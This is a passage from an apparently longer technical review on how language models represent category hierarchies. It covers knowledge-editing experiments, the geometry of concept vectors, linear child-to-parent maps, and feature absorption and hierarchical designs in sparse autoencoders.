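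These results are hard to reconcile with a strict stored hierarchy, in which changing the category would change nearly all the inherited properties. The low score for fine-tuning fits the comparison view, but ROME's score doesn't. The distributed view allows for both, because ROME changes what the model computes from the word "cobra", whereas fine-tuning may just make "dog" a more likely next word. A model that stored separate copies of properties with each animal would also change only partly, so the experiment doesn't rule out a hierarchy with copies, like Collins and Loftus's.

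Comparing edited models with people is unfair, because the people reasoned from an instruction they had read and did not have their memories edited. The prompted model is the closer match. It still did much worse than people, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models would probably do better. Following a prompt also differs from having learned a fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an answer fails if it mentions that the fact came from the prompt.

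Powell and colleagues tested both common and rare members of each category. Properties changed with the category slightly more often for rare members, by 0.05 with ROME and 0.01 with the prompt. *LMEnt* (2025) similarly reports that facts become harder to change through the prompt as a model forms stronger associations between the things they connect. A model may have more separately stored facts about Labradors than about Pekinese, and those facts would remain after a change of category.

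Newer editing methods still have trouble changing the facts that follow from an edit. On RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for this, *SUIT* (2025) reports logical generalisation scores of 0.19 to 0.26 for three methods that change a model's weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compares editing methods with retrieval, which looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B, retrieval scored 0.44 overall on RippleEdits, while the methods that change weights or add trained components scored 0.14 to 0.17. RippleEdits doesn't focus on categories, so these scores can't show whether a model edited with a newer method would say that a cobra barks.

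An invented taxonomy would make a cleaner test because the model couldn't have read anything else about its entities. If an edit moved entity A from one half of Sobotka and colleagues' tree to the other, A should keep two of its shared properties and exchange the other four.

### Editing the category itself

In a stored hierarchy, changing a general concept should affect all its members. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave concepts the definitions of other concepts. For example, if an edit redefines "publisher" as a very tall building, Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher.

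After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat reproduced the new definitions perfectly but changed fewer than 1% of its judgements about which things belonged to the concept. ROME and a related method, MEMIT, changed 31–36%. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues also found that existing methods struggle with knowledge related to an edited concept.

A person told that publishers are tall buildings would probably reject the definition and keep calling Victoria University Press a publisher. If a new definition only slightly changes which things a model counts as members of a category, that is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores categories. A more direct test of inheritance would be to add a harmless new property to "publisher" and ask whether Victoria University Press has it, because a model could accept the property without giving up anything it had already learned.

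## The geometry of general and specific words in language models

A model can change its answer to "what is a cobra?" without changing anything else about cobras, so it matters how the vectors for general and specific words are related. The easiest place to study this is a language model's last step, where it turns activations into a choice of next word. The model holds one fixed vector *g*(*y*) for every word *y* in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token, which may be only a piece of a word). It compares the final activation vector *h* with each of them:

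$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\,h\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,h\cdot g(y')}} .$$

The dot product $h\cdot g(y)$ is the score of the word $y$. Steering adds a vector $v$ to $h$, which changes each word's score by exactly $v\cdot g(y)$.

### A vector that moves only one concept

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what a vector for "animal" would have to look like if it moved that concept and nothing else. Earlier work had covered concepts with a natural opposite, such as male and female, where pairs like "king" and "queen" supply a direction. "Animal" has no opposite, so Park and colleagues start from the set of words that fall under it. One concept is below another if its set of words lies inside the other's. A vector represents "animal" if adding any positive amount of it, in any context, has two effects:

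- Animal words become more likely than before.
- Relative probabilities stay the same for everything below "animal", such as bird against fish, and for everything that varies independently of it, such as English against French.

These conditions are strict. If the vector raised the score of "dog" more than that of "cat", a step towards animals would also be a step from cats to dogs. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. All other words must share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues also fix the vector's length, so that for a concept *w*

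$$v_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert v_w \rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ falls under } w,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They then prove that

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0 .$$

The difference between the bird and animal vectors separates birds from other animals. Moving towards "animal" must not affect that distinction, so the animal vector has to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the difference. The bird vector is therefore the animal vector plus a component orthogonal to it.

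Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues use a measure in which concepts that vary independently are orthogonal. They estimate it by whitening, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening does not change the model's probabilities, but without it the predicted orthogonality does not hold in practice.

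The vectors for sibling categories such as bird, fish and mammal should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the three vectors lay on one line, any step along it that made mammals more likely would also change the odds of birds relative to fish.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose that "robin" has the word vector (3, 0, 0), "salmon" (0, 3, 0) and "dog" (0, 0, 3), and that "granite" is at the origin. The following concept vectors meet all the conditions:

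- bird (3, 0, 0), fish (0, 3, 0) and mammal (0, 0, 3)
- animal (1, 1, 1)

The step from animal to bird is (2, −1, −1), and its dot product with (1, 1, 1) is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The three categories are the corners of a triangle. The animal vector runs from the origin to the triangle's centre and meets it at a right angle. Steering changes the scores as follows:

| Vector added | robin | salmon | dog | granite |
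|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| bird | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird minus fish | +9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector multiplies the odds of "robin" against "granite" by $e^3$, or about 20, but does not change the odds of "robin" against "salmon".

The word "penguin" would also need a dot product of exactly 9 with the bird vector, the same as "robin". The ideal theory therefore does not allow for typicality. Park and colleagues expect real words to scatter a little around the common value, and a typicality gradient could be part of that scatter. But their method estimates a concept's vector by finding a direction along which the concept's words differ as little as possible. Ranking birds along that direction would be a poor test for typicality, because the method partly removes it.

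### The WordNet test

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words by meaning and links the groups with is-a relations. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google whose word vectors have 2,048 dimensions. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members scored close to 1 for most categories and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also dropped to about 0. The estimated vectors therefore generalise to words not used in the fit.

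They also calculated how steering between two broad categories changes the log-odds of word pairs. The table gives the average change and the standard deviation across pairs.

| Steering | Change between the broad categories | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
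| scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The averages match the prediction, but the odds within individual pairs still shift. A difference of 1.2 in log-odds changes the odds by a factor of more than three, so steering towards animals can noticeably favour a particular mammal over a particular reptile, or the reverse.

The main result is that the cosine between each parent vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0 in both Gemma and Llama 3 8B. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so this result needs controls. In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. That shift is expected, because subtracting an unrelated vector from a child always leaves a vector that points away from the unrelated one. In the example above, the cosine between fish and bird minus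 fish is −0.71. The control does show that children contain their own parent's vector and not just any category's.

A more serious worry is that the parent's words include the child's. Suppose that the child category is {dog, sandwich, running}, that the parent adds {France, scientist, diamond}, and that each word has a random vector of squared length *d*, at right angles to all the others. If a category's vector is the average of its words, then

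$$v_{\text{child}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}} = \frac{3d}{3 \times 6} = \frac{d}{6}, \qquad v_{\text{parent}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}} = \frac{6d}{6 \times 6} = \frac{d}{6} .$$

The two are equal, so the step from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent even though the categories are nonsense. Shuffled vectors gave the same result in the actual test.

Park and colleagues broke this dependence by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words. For random vectors, the samples then overlap too little to keep the expected cosine at 0. If each category's vector is the average of its sampled words, and the child has half of its parent's words, the expected cosine is about −0.24. The cosines for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near 0, because real animal words have enough in common that two different samples give nearly the same vector.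 This similarity reflects meaning, but any set of vectors that places similar words together would have it.

### Critics of the simplex and the right angles

Park added those controls in response to a blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which had argued that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines. Park also recalculated the post's example of sadness and joy, neither of which is a kind of the other. The cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, so the two are not orthogonal.

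The simplex claim held up less well. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues showed that random categories also form simplices, and that untrained word vectors have the same geometry once whitened. A few points in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never lie on a common line or plane, so finding a simplex is almost no evidence of how a model represents categories. Park replied by stressing a different prediction, that each category's words should cluster at their own corner of the simplex, but acknowledged that in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

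### How word counts can produce a tree

For language models, the coarse-to-fine prediction of Saxe and colleagues' linear theory depends on whether word use favours broad distinctions, which the theory leaves open. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, supply the missing step. They assume that two words appear near each other more often the fewer is-a links separate them in WordNet. For two words *i* and *j*, let $R_{ij}$ be how often they occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. They use the measure

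$$M_{ij} = \frac{2(R_{ij} - 1)}{R_{ij} + 1},$$

which is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that meet three times as often, and never more than 2. In English Wikipedia it fell roughly exponentially with the number of links *d*, along the curve $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235 d}$. This gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two links and 0.05 for three. Individual pairs scatter around these averages, and the theory at first ignores the scatter.

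Word2vec learns its vectors from such counts, and their dot products approximately equal the entries of *M*. The directions in which the vectors vary most are therefore the leading eigenvectors of *M*, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

A tree of seven words shows what those directions are. Organism is at the top, plant and animal are below it, flower and tree are kinds of plant, and bird and fish are kinds of animal. Consider a direction that gives bird +1, fish −1 and every other word 0. Flower is equally far from bird and fish, so the two contributions to it cancel, and the same is true of every word except bird and fish themselves. Multiplying by *M* returns the same pattern, scaled by $f(0) - f(2) = 1.97 - 0.17 = 1.80$, which makes the pattern an eigenvector. The argument works for any fork in a symmetrical tree. *M* falls apart into separate blocks, one for each fork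 and one for patterns that depend only on how general a word is. For the seven words, the fitted curve gives these values:

| Direction | Variance |
|---|---|
| all seven words, with the same sign | 3.47 |
| animal, bird and fish against plant, flower and tree | 2.71 |
| bird against fish | 1.80 |
| flower against tree | 1.80 |
| three remaining patterns | 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 |

Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds whenever co-occurrence falls with distance. The strongest direction gives every word the same sign, and the main split at a higher fork has at least as much variance as the main split at a lower one. This is because the block for a lower fork sits inside the block for a higher fork, and enlarging such a matrix can't reduce its largest eigenvalue. In the example, the closeness of "animal" to both "bird" and "fish" adds to the variance of the split between animals and plants,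 whereas the split between bird and fish involves only two words. Splits at the same height have equal variance, so real data may mix them, and a researcher could find one direction that separates both birds from fish and flowers from trees.

### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

The test used the 11,735 words that had one clear meaning and were a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. Nava and Wyart gave each word one parent, skipping over unsuitable words in between, and sampled symmetrical trees of 15 words with two branches at every fork. Only 21 general words, such as "organism" and "cognition", had enough suitable words below them. The researchers drew up to 5,000 trees for each.

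They compared the *k* strongest directions of the real vectors with the *k* strongest that the theory predicts. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages *k*/15 by chance, or 0.27 for four directions. Both word2vec and Gemma 2B's word vectors scored well above a control that assigned vectors to the wrong words. Both also beat a stricter control that kept each tree's own 15 vectors and only swapped their positions. Trees of seven words allowed 144 starting points, and most still beat the stricter control.

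The word2vec result is little more than a check on the assumption, because Nava and Wyart computed those vectors directly from the co-occurrence table to which they had fitted the curve. The Gemma result is more informative because Gemma was trained to predict text, without using the table. However, the selected 15-word trees are more regular than most of WordNet, and the proof holds exactly only for symmetrical trees.

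The agreement was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, where Nava and Wyart recorded the activations produced by a word on its own, such as "Animal". The coarse-to-fine order that the distributed view predicts therefore appears in a language model, but more clearly in the vectors it uses to choose words than in the middle layers, where it would have to draw inferences.

Nava and Wyart then built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated the test for orthogonality. As in Gemma, steps from parent to child were nearly orthogonal to the parent, and random parents gave cosines far from 0. These vectors did not come from a model and were not designed for steering, so near-orthogonality is poor evidence that Gemma has a mechanism for hierarchies.

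### From child to parent by a linear map

If a child's vector contains its parent's, a single matrix might be able to extract the parent from any child. Researchers had found such maps between word2vec-style embeddings by 2014. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for them in the middle layers, and included names that run to several tokens. They gave a model an item and several possible parents to choose from, and approximated what it does between two layers by

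$$\text{parent} \approx W\,\text{child} + b .$$

They estimated *W* from eight examples by measuring how small changes in the child's activations affect the later activations for the parent. Each level of each hierarchy had its own map. Running a map backwards from a parent gives a direction that the parent's children should share. The tests used branches left out of the fit. For example, the maps for places were fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

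One test was whether the direction that best matched an item belonged to its true parent. The other was causal. Sakata and colleagues subtracted the true parent's direction, added another parent's, and checked whether the model then found the new parent more likely. These are the proportions of successes for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Organisms | People | Organisations | Places | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
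| Parent identified | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Answer switched to new parent | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

For organisms, averaging the activations of a parent's known children did worse on both tests, scoring 0.44 and 0.18. The model had already classified all the items correctly, so failures reflect the linear map more than gaps in the model's knowledge. In one failure, the map correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then put cetaceans among the fish, a mistake that would be expected from a readout that depends on similarity.

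Even when a map can identify a word's parent, the model may not rely on that information. In Qwen3 14B, the maps identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time but switched the model's answer only 12% of the time. Maps also transferred badly between domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map fitted to one domain could often still identify parents in another, but steering with it mostly failed. In Collins and Quillian's model, the same kind of is-a link joins canary to bird and Scottish terrier to dog. These language models seem to have no such general operation, or at least none that a linear map can capture.

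### A geometry the model uses, or a trace of its text?

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what a concept vector should do when someone steers with it. Nava and Wyart derive it from word counts, and conclude that it may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Both accounts could be right, since the first is about the geometry's use and the second is about its origin. A model might well rely on a pattern that comes from the statistics of its text.

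The artificial vectors show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it is the only cause in Gemma. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, report that the similarities between concepts agree across language models in a way that co-occurrence can't fully explain. But they compared models with one another, not with a tree. They also found that context moves each concept in its own direction, which may be one reason a theory with one fixed vector per word fits the middle layers less well.

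An experiment with invented words could settle where this geometry comes from. A researcher could train a model on text in which "dax" constantly appears beside the names of one category, while the sentences describe it as a member of another. The vector for "dax" should end up near the first category if co-occurrence counts alone shape the geometry, and near the second if the vectors reflect what the sentences mean.

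Testing whether a model uses the geometry requires changing activations in the middle layers and then asking the model about properties. The researcher would take the activations for "canary" and replace the part shared by animals with the part shared by plants, keeping whatever is specific to canaries. If the model infers breathing from the shared part, it should stop saying that canaries breathe but still say that they are yellow. If the geometry is present but the model doesn't use it, the answers should change no more than they do after an equally large shift in a random direction.

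Existing steering results can't replace this experiment. Park and colleagues' steering acts after the model has finished computing, so it changes the words the model outputs but not what it infers. Sakata and colleagues changed the answer to a question about the parent, but the fine-tuned Llama 2 that renamed cobras as dogs shows that few other inferences may change as a result. The obvious extension is to switch a dolphin's parent from mammal to fish and then ask whether dolphins have gills.

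Even a clear success would not be evidence of stored is-a links. In the three-dimensional example, a matrix whose nine entries are all ⅓ maps the vectors for bird, fish and mammal to (1, 1, 1), the vector for animal. This linear map from child to parent is perfect only because the three vectors overlap, and the distributed view says general concepts are this overlap. Distances are even less informative about links because they have no direction. In the seven-word tree, "bird" is two links from both "organism" and "fish". Nava and Wyart's theory predicts the same similarity for both pairs, although a bird is an organism and not a fish.

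## Parent and child latents in sparse autoencoders

A bird latent should be active whenever a penguin latent is, but not the reverse, so patterns of activity can show which of two concepts is more general, while distances between vectors cannot. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) therefore seem well suited to finding an activation hierarchy, but the way researchers train them tends to break it up, even when the network's own activations contain it.

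### Splitting

When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, several specific latents often replace one general latent, a pattern they call feature splitting. For example, latents for algebra and geometry may replace a latent for mathematics.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple split in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one latent was active on words beginning with a capital "L" and another on words beginning with a lower-case "l". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier makes few false alarms and misses few cases.

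A split like this does little harm, since anyone who wants "starts with L" can combine the two latents. But it doesn't show that the network makes the distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data that had only two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. An SAE could therefore divide "bird" into many latents even if the network doesn't distinguish that many kinds of bird.

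### Why absorption lowers the penalty

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still there. Suppose that 5% of inputs are about penguins and 15% are about other birds. The network represents "bird" with a direction *b* and "penguin" with a direction *p*, both of length one and at right angles. Its activation vector is *b* for other birds and *b* + *p* for penguins. Two dictionaries reconstruct these vectors perfectly:

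| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the bird latent | *b* | *b* |
| Direction of the penguin latent | *p* | *b* + *p* |
| Active on other birds (15% of inputs) | bird | bird |
| Active on penguins (5% of inputs) | bird and penguin | penguin only |
| Average number of active latents per input | 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 |

With absorption, the penguin latent supplies both directions by itself, so the penalty is lower.

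Chanin and colleagues proved that there is a continuous path from one dictionary to the other. Let δ be the share of the bird direction that the penguin latent has taken over. The penalty is then

$$0.05\,(2-\delta) + 0.15 ,$$

which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. Training by small adjustments can therefore drift all the way to absorption. Many SAEs keep every decoder direction at length one, which reduces the advantage. The penguin latent must then reach a value of √2 to reconstruct a penguin, and the penalty is about 0.22, still below 0.25.

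TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they allow only a fixed number of active latents. Absorption frees a place for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a simulated TopK SAE.

They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the first absorbed the second, more general feature, but the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

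In real networks, features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature, absorption became partial:

| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent combines the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent makes up the difference when the general feature is strong. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occasionally occurred without the general one, so absorption does not require a strict is-a relation.

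In the bird example, absorption saves 0.05, the frequency of penguins. Absorption saves more for a common bird with its own latent than for a rare one, so the incentive to leave robins out of the bird latent is at least as strong as the incentive to leave out penguins. A bird latent's inactivity on some birds is therefore not evidence that the network treats them as untypical.

### The evidence from first letters

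Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real network using the first letter of a word, a general feature that they could check on thousands of inputs. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter and trained a linear probe to read the letter from the model's activations. They then compared the probe with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

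One latent appeared to represent words beginning with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" was active instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "S", about a fifth as high as the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the "S" direction.

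Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for "S", relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent changed the score by as much as 0.5. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "S" direction from the "short" latent, setting the latent to zero had little effect. The model was therefore relying on the part of the latent that encoded the first letter.

They calculated an absorption rate from the words whose first letter the probe identified correctly. A word counted as absorption if the main latents for its letter were all inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate over letters reached about 0.35 and was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones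 for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The true rates may be higher, because the measure ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. But Chanin and colleagues set its thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated its false positive rate. The measure also works only in the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the information about the letter has already moved to the end of the prompt. Spelling is also not a taxonomy of things, so the rates may not apply to categories such as penguins and birds.

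### Saving activity instead of storage

Absorption looks like the opposite of cognitive economy, because the penguin latent has its own copy of the bird direction, and the latents for robins and hawks may have one too.

Cognitive economy saves storage, whereas absorption reduces the number of active latents. An SAE's dictionary has a fixed size, so a copy of the bird direction takes up no extra space, but each additional active latent adds to the sparsity penalty. Murphy and colleagues similarly suggest that people store extra copies of a property to save time.

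The copies can mislead an experimenter who switches latents off to find out where knowledge is stored:

| Latent switched off | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| bird | all birds lose the bird direction | penguins keep it and other birds lose it |
| penguin | penguins lose only the penguin direction | penguins lose both directions |

With separate latents, the results match the strict stored hierarchy. After absorption, they suggest that the network stores a separate copy of general knowledge with penguins. Both columns use the same network, so the difference comes only from the dictionary. An experimenter could avoid this problem by removing the direction *b* itself from the activations, regardless of which latents supply it.

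The general content can sometimes be recovered from the specific latents. Shi and colleagues describe work by Leask and colleagues, who trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each. In similar work, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". These results show that specific latents share components, but do not show that the network uses those components separately.

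### Is absorption in the network or in the autoencoder?

In the artificial data, absorption can only come from the SAE, since the general and specific features had separate directions before training. Absorption doesn't require superposition, because those directions were at right angles. The "short" example supports the same conclusion for a real network, because the probe found one direction for "S" that also worked for "short", even though the main "S" latent was inactive on that word.

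A missing parent latent may not be an error of the SAE. The proof covers one family of dictionaries, and Shi and colleagues note that it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Researchers measure absorption rates by comparing latents with a probe they trained, and the network may not divide information as the probe does. If a network had a single direction for penguins and no separate bird direction, a penguin latent that included the bird information would describe the network correctly.

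Changing the width of the dictionary can't settle the matter, because wide dictionaries tend to absorb general features, while those with too few latents tend to merge features that often occur together, including general features with specific ones. Shi and colleagues call this merging "hedging".

A better test would use inputs about penguins on which the bird latent is inactive. A researcher could find the bird direction by training a probe only on other birds, and check whether the probe also identifies the penguins. The researcher could then remove that direction and ask the network whether penguins have feathers. If the probe identifies the penguins and removing the direction changes the answers, the network was using a general bird representation that the SAE did not capture.

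### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known remedy. Bussmann and colleagues introduced the version with nested dictionaries in 2025. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations as well as possible on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary.

In the bird example, suppose that the small dictionary contains the bird latent and only the large one contains the penguin latent. If the bird latent is inactive on penguins, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing of them, and its error rises from 1 to 2. For a partial absorption δ, its error on a penguin rises by δ², while the penalty falls by λδ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. If both dictionaries' errors count equally, the total is lowest at

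$$\delta = \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

as long as λ is at most 2. With a weight of 0.2, the bird latent keeps 90% of its strength on penguins. In an ordinary SAE, any positive weight favours complete absorption. By this calculation, nesting reduces absorption a great deal but leaves a little of it.

Hedging can also occur in the small dictionary. Since a quarter of the birds are penguins, the small dictionary's error is lowest when the bird latent's direction is *b* + ¼*p*, which adds a slight penguin component to the reconstruction of every robin. The larger dictionary has a separate penguin latent, so reducing its error pushes the bird latent's direction back toward *b*.

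### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Researchers can also build a hierarchy into the SAE itself, rather than encourage one through training. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each latent of an ordinary TopK SAE its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child latents. The small SAE runs only when the parent is active and activates at most one child. The reconstruction adds the child's direction to the parent's, following Park and colleagues' account of how language models represent categories.

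Muchane and colleagues trained this hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B as it processed Wikipedia articles. The H-SAE reconstructed the activations better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and showed less absorption on a first-letter test. Its latents for a sentence also overlapped more with those for the sentence's translation. Among the eight strongest top-level latents for an English sentence and the eight for its French translation, an average of 8.4 appeared in only one set, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE.

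Muchane and colleagues relied mainly on examples to show that the hierarchy was meaningful. A latent for marriage had children for engagement, marriage and divorce, and a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area had one for Stanford. These groups are sensible, but divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area. A child latent can narrow its parent's topic without having an is-a relation to the parent, and few properties would then pass from parent to child.

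Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, let the tree change during training. A child can be active only when its parent is, and the latents at each level, together with those above it, must reconstruct the activations. Training periodically moves unused children to parents that are often active or reconstruct their inputs poorly. In GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE showed less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. However, it had more latents that were never active, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree.

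The more important finding may be that activity alone often identifies the wrong parents. One latent in a Tree SAE had no clear meaning but was active on about 20% of words. Many other latents were active only when it was, so it looked like their parent. Another latent stood for times, such as "today" and "morning". By the usual test, its children included a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words.

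Cao and colleagues therefore added a condition. They trained a probe to detect the inputs that activate the child, and required both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to align with the probe's direction. This excluded the political latent. Tree SAEs had far more pairs that passed both tests than the other SAEs, although partly because their training encourages such alignment.

The condition could also reject a true parent. In the bird example, a probe can distinguish penguins from everything else using the direction *p* alone. The bird direction is at right angles to *p*, so "bird" would then score zero as a parent of "penguin".

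### A different meaning of "absorption"

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. In Chanin and colleagues' examples, the child latent activates in place of the parent latent. *HiPACE* describes latents for apples, bananas and pears merging into a shared fruit direction, which leaves the parent without separate children.

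The arithmetic is different too. Suppose that *k* kinds of fruit are present at once, and that each differs from the shared fruit direction by a component of length α at right angles to it. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λ*k* and leave no error. A single fruit latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²*k*. Merging is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

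For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two kinds of fruit present and 0.33 with four. With only one kind present, merging never helps, so this explanation applies mainly to inputs that mention several members of a category together.

The evidence from a real network is mixed. In Pythia 160M, Zhang and colleagues' preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, but their theory required −0.6 or lower. They then developed another measure, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on new categories. But adding the parent's direction to the activations changed the network's output as much as adding the child's, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two directions.

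A lower rate of "absorption" could mean that parents are active on more of their children's inputs, or that more children have their own latents. Matryoshka SAEs have lower rates on first-letter tests, but those rates measure only whether parents are active on their children's inputs.

### What a good hierarchy requires

First-letter tests measure how often a general latent is missing, but they don't show whether the rest of the hierarchy makes sense. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out a fuller list of requirements. Each latent should have a recognisable meaning, a parent should be more general than its children, and siblings should resemble one another. The remaining requirements concern activity:

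| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Implication | how often the parent is active when the child is |
| Dominance | when both are active, how often the parent is at least as active as the child |
| Refinement | how often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Correlation | whether the parent's activity rises with that of its most active child, on inputs where some child is active |

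Five invented images show how these can disagree:

| Image | Bird latent | Robin latent | Penguin latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin in a tree | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| robin close up | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| penguin colony | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| penguin close up | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| hawk | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The bird latent is active on every robin and penguin, so implication is perfect. Refinement is 0.8, because four of the five birds activate a child latent. But dominance is 1 for robins and 0 for penguins, and the correlation is −1, because the bird latent weakens as the strongest child becomes more active. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, which resembles the partial absorption Chanin and colleagues had found in artificial data.

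To measure generality without human labels, they calculated how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. A bird latent should respond to more varied images than a penguin latent, so a pair counts as correctly ordered if the parent's images are less similar to one another than the child's are. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a known hierarchy of categories, 94% of pairs were correctly ordered, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

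### Six kinds of autoencoder compared

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on activations from three networks that process images: CLIP, trained on images with captions; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Most of the SAEs don't specify which latent is the parent of which, so the researchers inferred the links from activity. They linked two latents if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred when the parent was also active, then removed small isolated groups and latents with very many children. For the H-SAE, they kept the built-in links.

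The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Except for the H-SAE, which had 6,137 latents, each dictionary had 6,144.

| Type of SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (separate groups of latents) | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active latents | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
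| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

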